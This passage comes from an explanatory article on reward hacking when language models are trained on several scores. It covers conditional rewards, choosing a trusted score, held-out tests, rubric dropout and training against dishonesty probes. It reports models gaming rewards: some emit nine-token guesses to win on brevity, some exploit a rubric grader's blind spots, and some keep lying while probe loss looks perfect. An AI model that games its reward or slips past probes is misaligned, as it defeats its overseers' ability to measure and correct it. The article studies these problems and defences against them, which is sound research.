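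|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 7.6% | 497 | 0.3% |
| Correctness only | 63.4% | 310 | 11.8% |
| Correctness plus brevity | 22.0% | 9 | 20.7% |
| 0.9 correctness, 0.1 brevity | 21.3% | 9 | 20.0% |
| Brevity counts only if correct | 58.1% | 175 | 33.2% |

With both sums, the model ended up writing only a guess, about nine tokens long. In another test, the second score rewarded any answer that was a negative number. The 0.9 and 0.1 weights worked for the 4-billion-parameter model, which solved 61.6% of problems. With the same weights, the smaller Qwen3-1.7B solved only 4.0%, compared with 48.1% when trained on correctness alone, so weights that work for one model may fail for another.

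The last row of the table shows their defence, which lets the other scores count only when a trusted score is satisfied. If C and B are 1 for a correct and a brief answer and 0 otherwise, the reward is

C(1 + B) / 2

A short wrong answer scores 0, a long correct one 0.5 and a short correct one 1. In the two-policy example, the terse policy then averages 0.10 and the careful policy 0.51. The model trained this way solved slightly fewer problems than the one trained on correctness alone, but its answers were 44% shorter.

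Li and colleagues decide which score to trust by training the model briefly on each score alone and choosing the one that moves it least from its original behaviour. A score that can be raised by an easy trick tends to push the model towards answers it would almost never have given before. Correctness moved the model least in every test, and on mathematics the other scores moved it 2.8 to 23 times as far.

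That choice was easier than it may be elsewhere, because the correctness score compared each answer with a known solution. A reward model's correctness output is trained only to imitate people's ratings. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that a score can cause little movement and still not match the true goal. A score that gave every answer the same mark, for instance, would not move the model at all, so this method would rate it as trustworthy.

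### Which scores to keep out of training

One cautious policy is to keep some extra scores out of training and use them only as tests. Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show the benefit in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, where they trained an image generator on CLIP, a score for how well a picture matches its description. CLIP rose by 7.3% over 400 steps, but HPS and HP, which predict people's preferences and were tracked but not trained on, fell by 2.8% and 4.4%.

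A third monitored score, ICT, rose by 6.2%, so a developer who had kept only ICT out of training would have seen no warning. In the paper's comparison, ICT and HP each predicted people's choices correctly about 88% of the time. An accurate test can therefore still miss the same problems as the training score.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found a similar problem in language models trained on scores from one AI grader, which used a rubric (a list of criteria). A separate panel of three AI judges checked the results. Using a stronger grader reduced the exploitation but did not end it. When the rubric left out important faults, even strong graders using it preferred the trained model, while judges without the rubric preferred the model from before training. A useful held-out test therefore needs different criteria as well as a different grader.

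*Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes a compromise in which training ignores a random selection of the criteria at each step. The model can't rely on any one criterion, but it eventually trains on all of them, so a developer still needs a test that isn't used in training. The method did not prevent a severe loss of correctness in an experiment by Li and colleagues with scores for correctness, brevity and negative answers.

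The alternative is to train on the extra scores and accept that they become less useful as tests. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz has argued against ever training on such internal signals, while the researcher Neel Nanda considers it a reasonable subject for research. The best evidence for this approach is that training with refitted probes raised honesty considerably. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* found that newly fitted probes could still detect dishonesty after training, with an AUC of 0.98 to 0.99, compared with 0.99 before. But these figures come from labelled examples like those used to fit the probes. They show that the features still encode dishonesty, but not that a probe would catch the lies the trained model still tells.

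The evidence for all these successes with probes comes from some other measurement. GPT-4 judged the comments on poems, a text classifier counted the toxic replies, and a separate test measured honesty. Researchers who looked only at the fixed probe's loss would have seen a perfect result from models that still complied with harmful requests. Developers can reasonably train on some extra scores, but they need at least one score they don't train on to find out whether the training worked.

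A developer who keeps a score out of training gives up whatever improvement it could have produced and has to pay for labels or judges that only test the model. The score also needs checking from time to time, because it can become less accurate even if nobody optimises it. When Wehner and Fritz trained their model with a text classifier and no probe, a newly fitted probe detected toxicity with an AUC of 0.770, compared with 0.926 after training with one probe.

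A held-out score also becomes less reliable with repeated use. Suppose a developer trains 20 versions of a model and releases the one with the highest held-out score. If true quality and measurement error are normally distributed with equal variance, the released version's score will on average be 2.6 standard deviations of quality above the mean, but its true quality will be only 1.3 above, so half of its apparent advantage is luck. To measure the real gain, the developer has to test that version again with a score whose errors are unrelated to those of the first.
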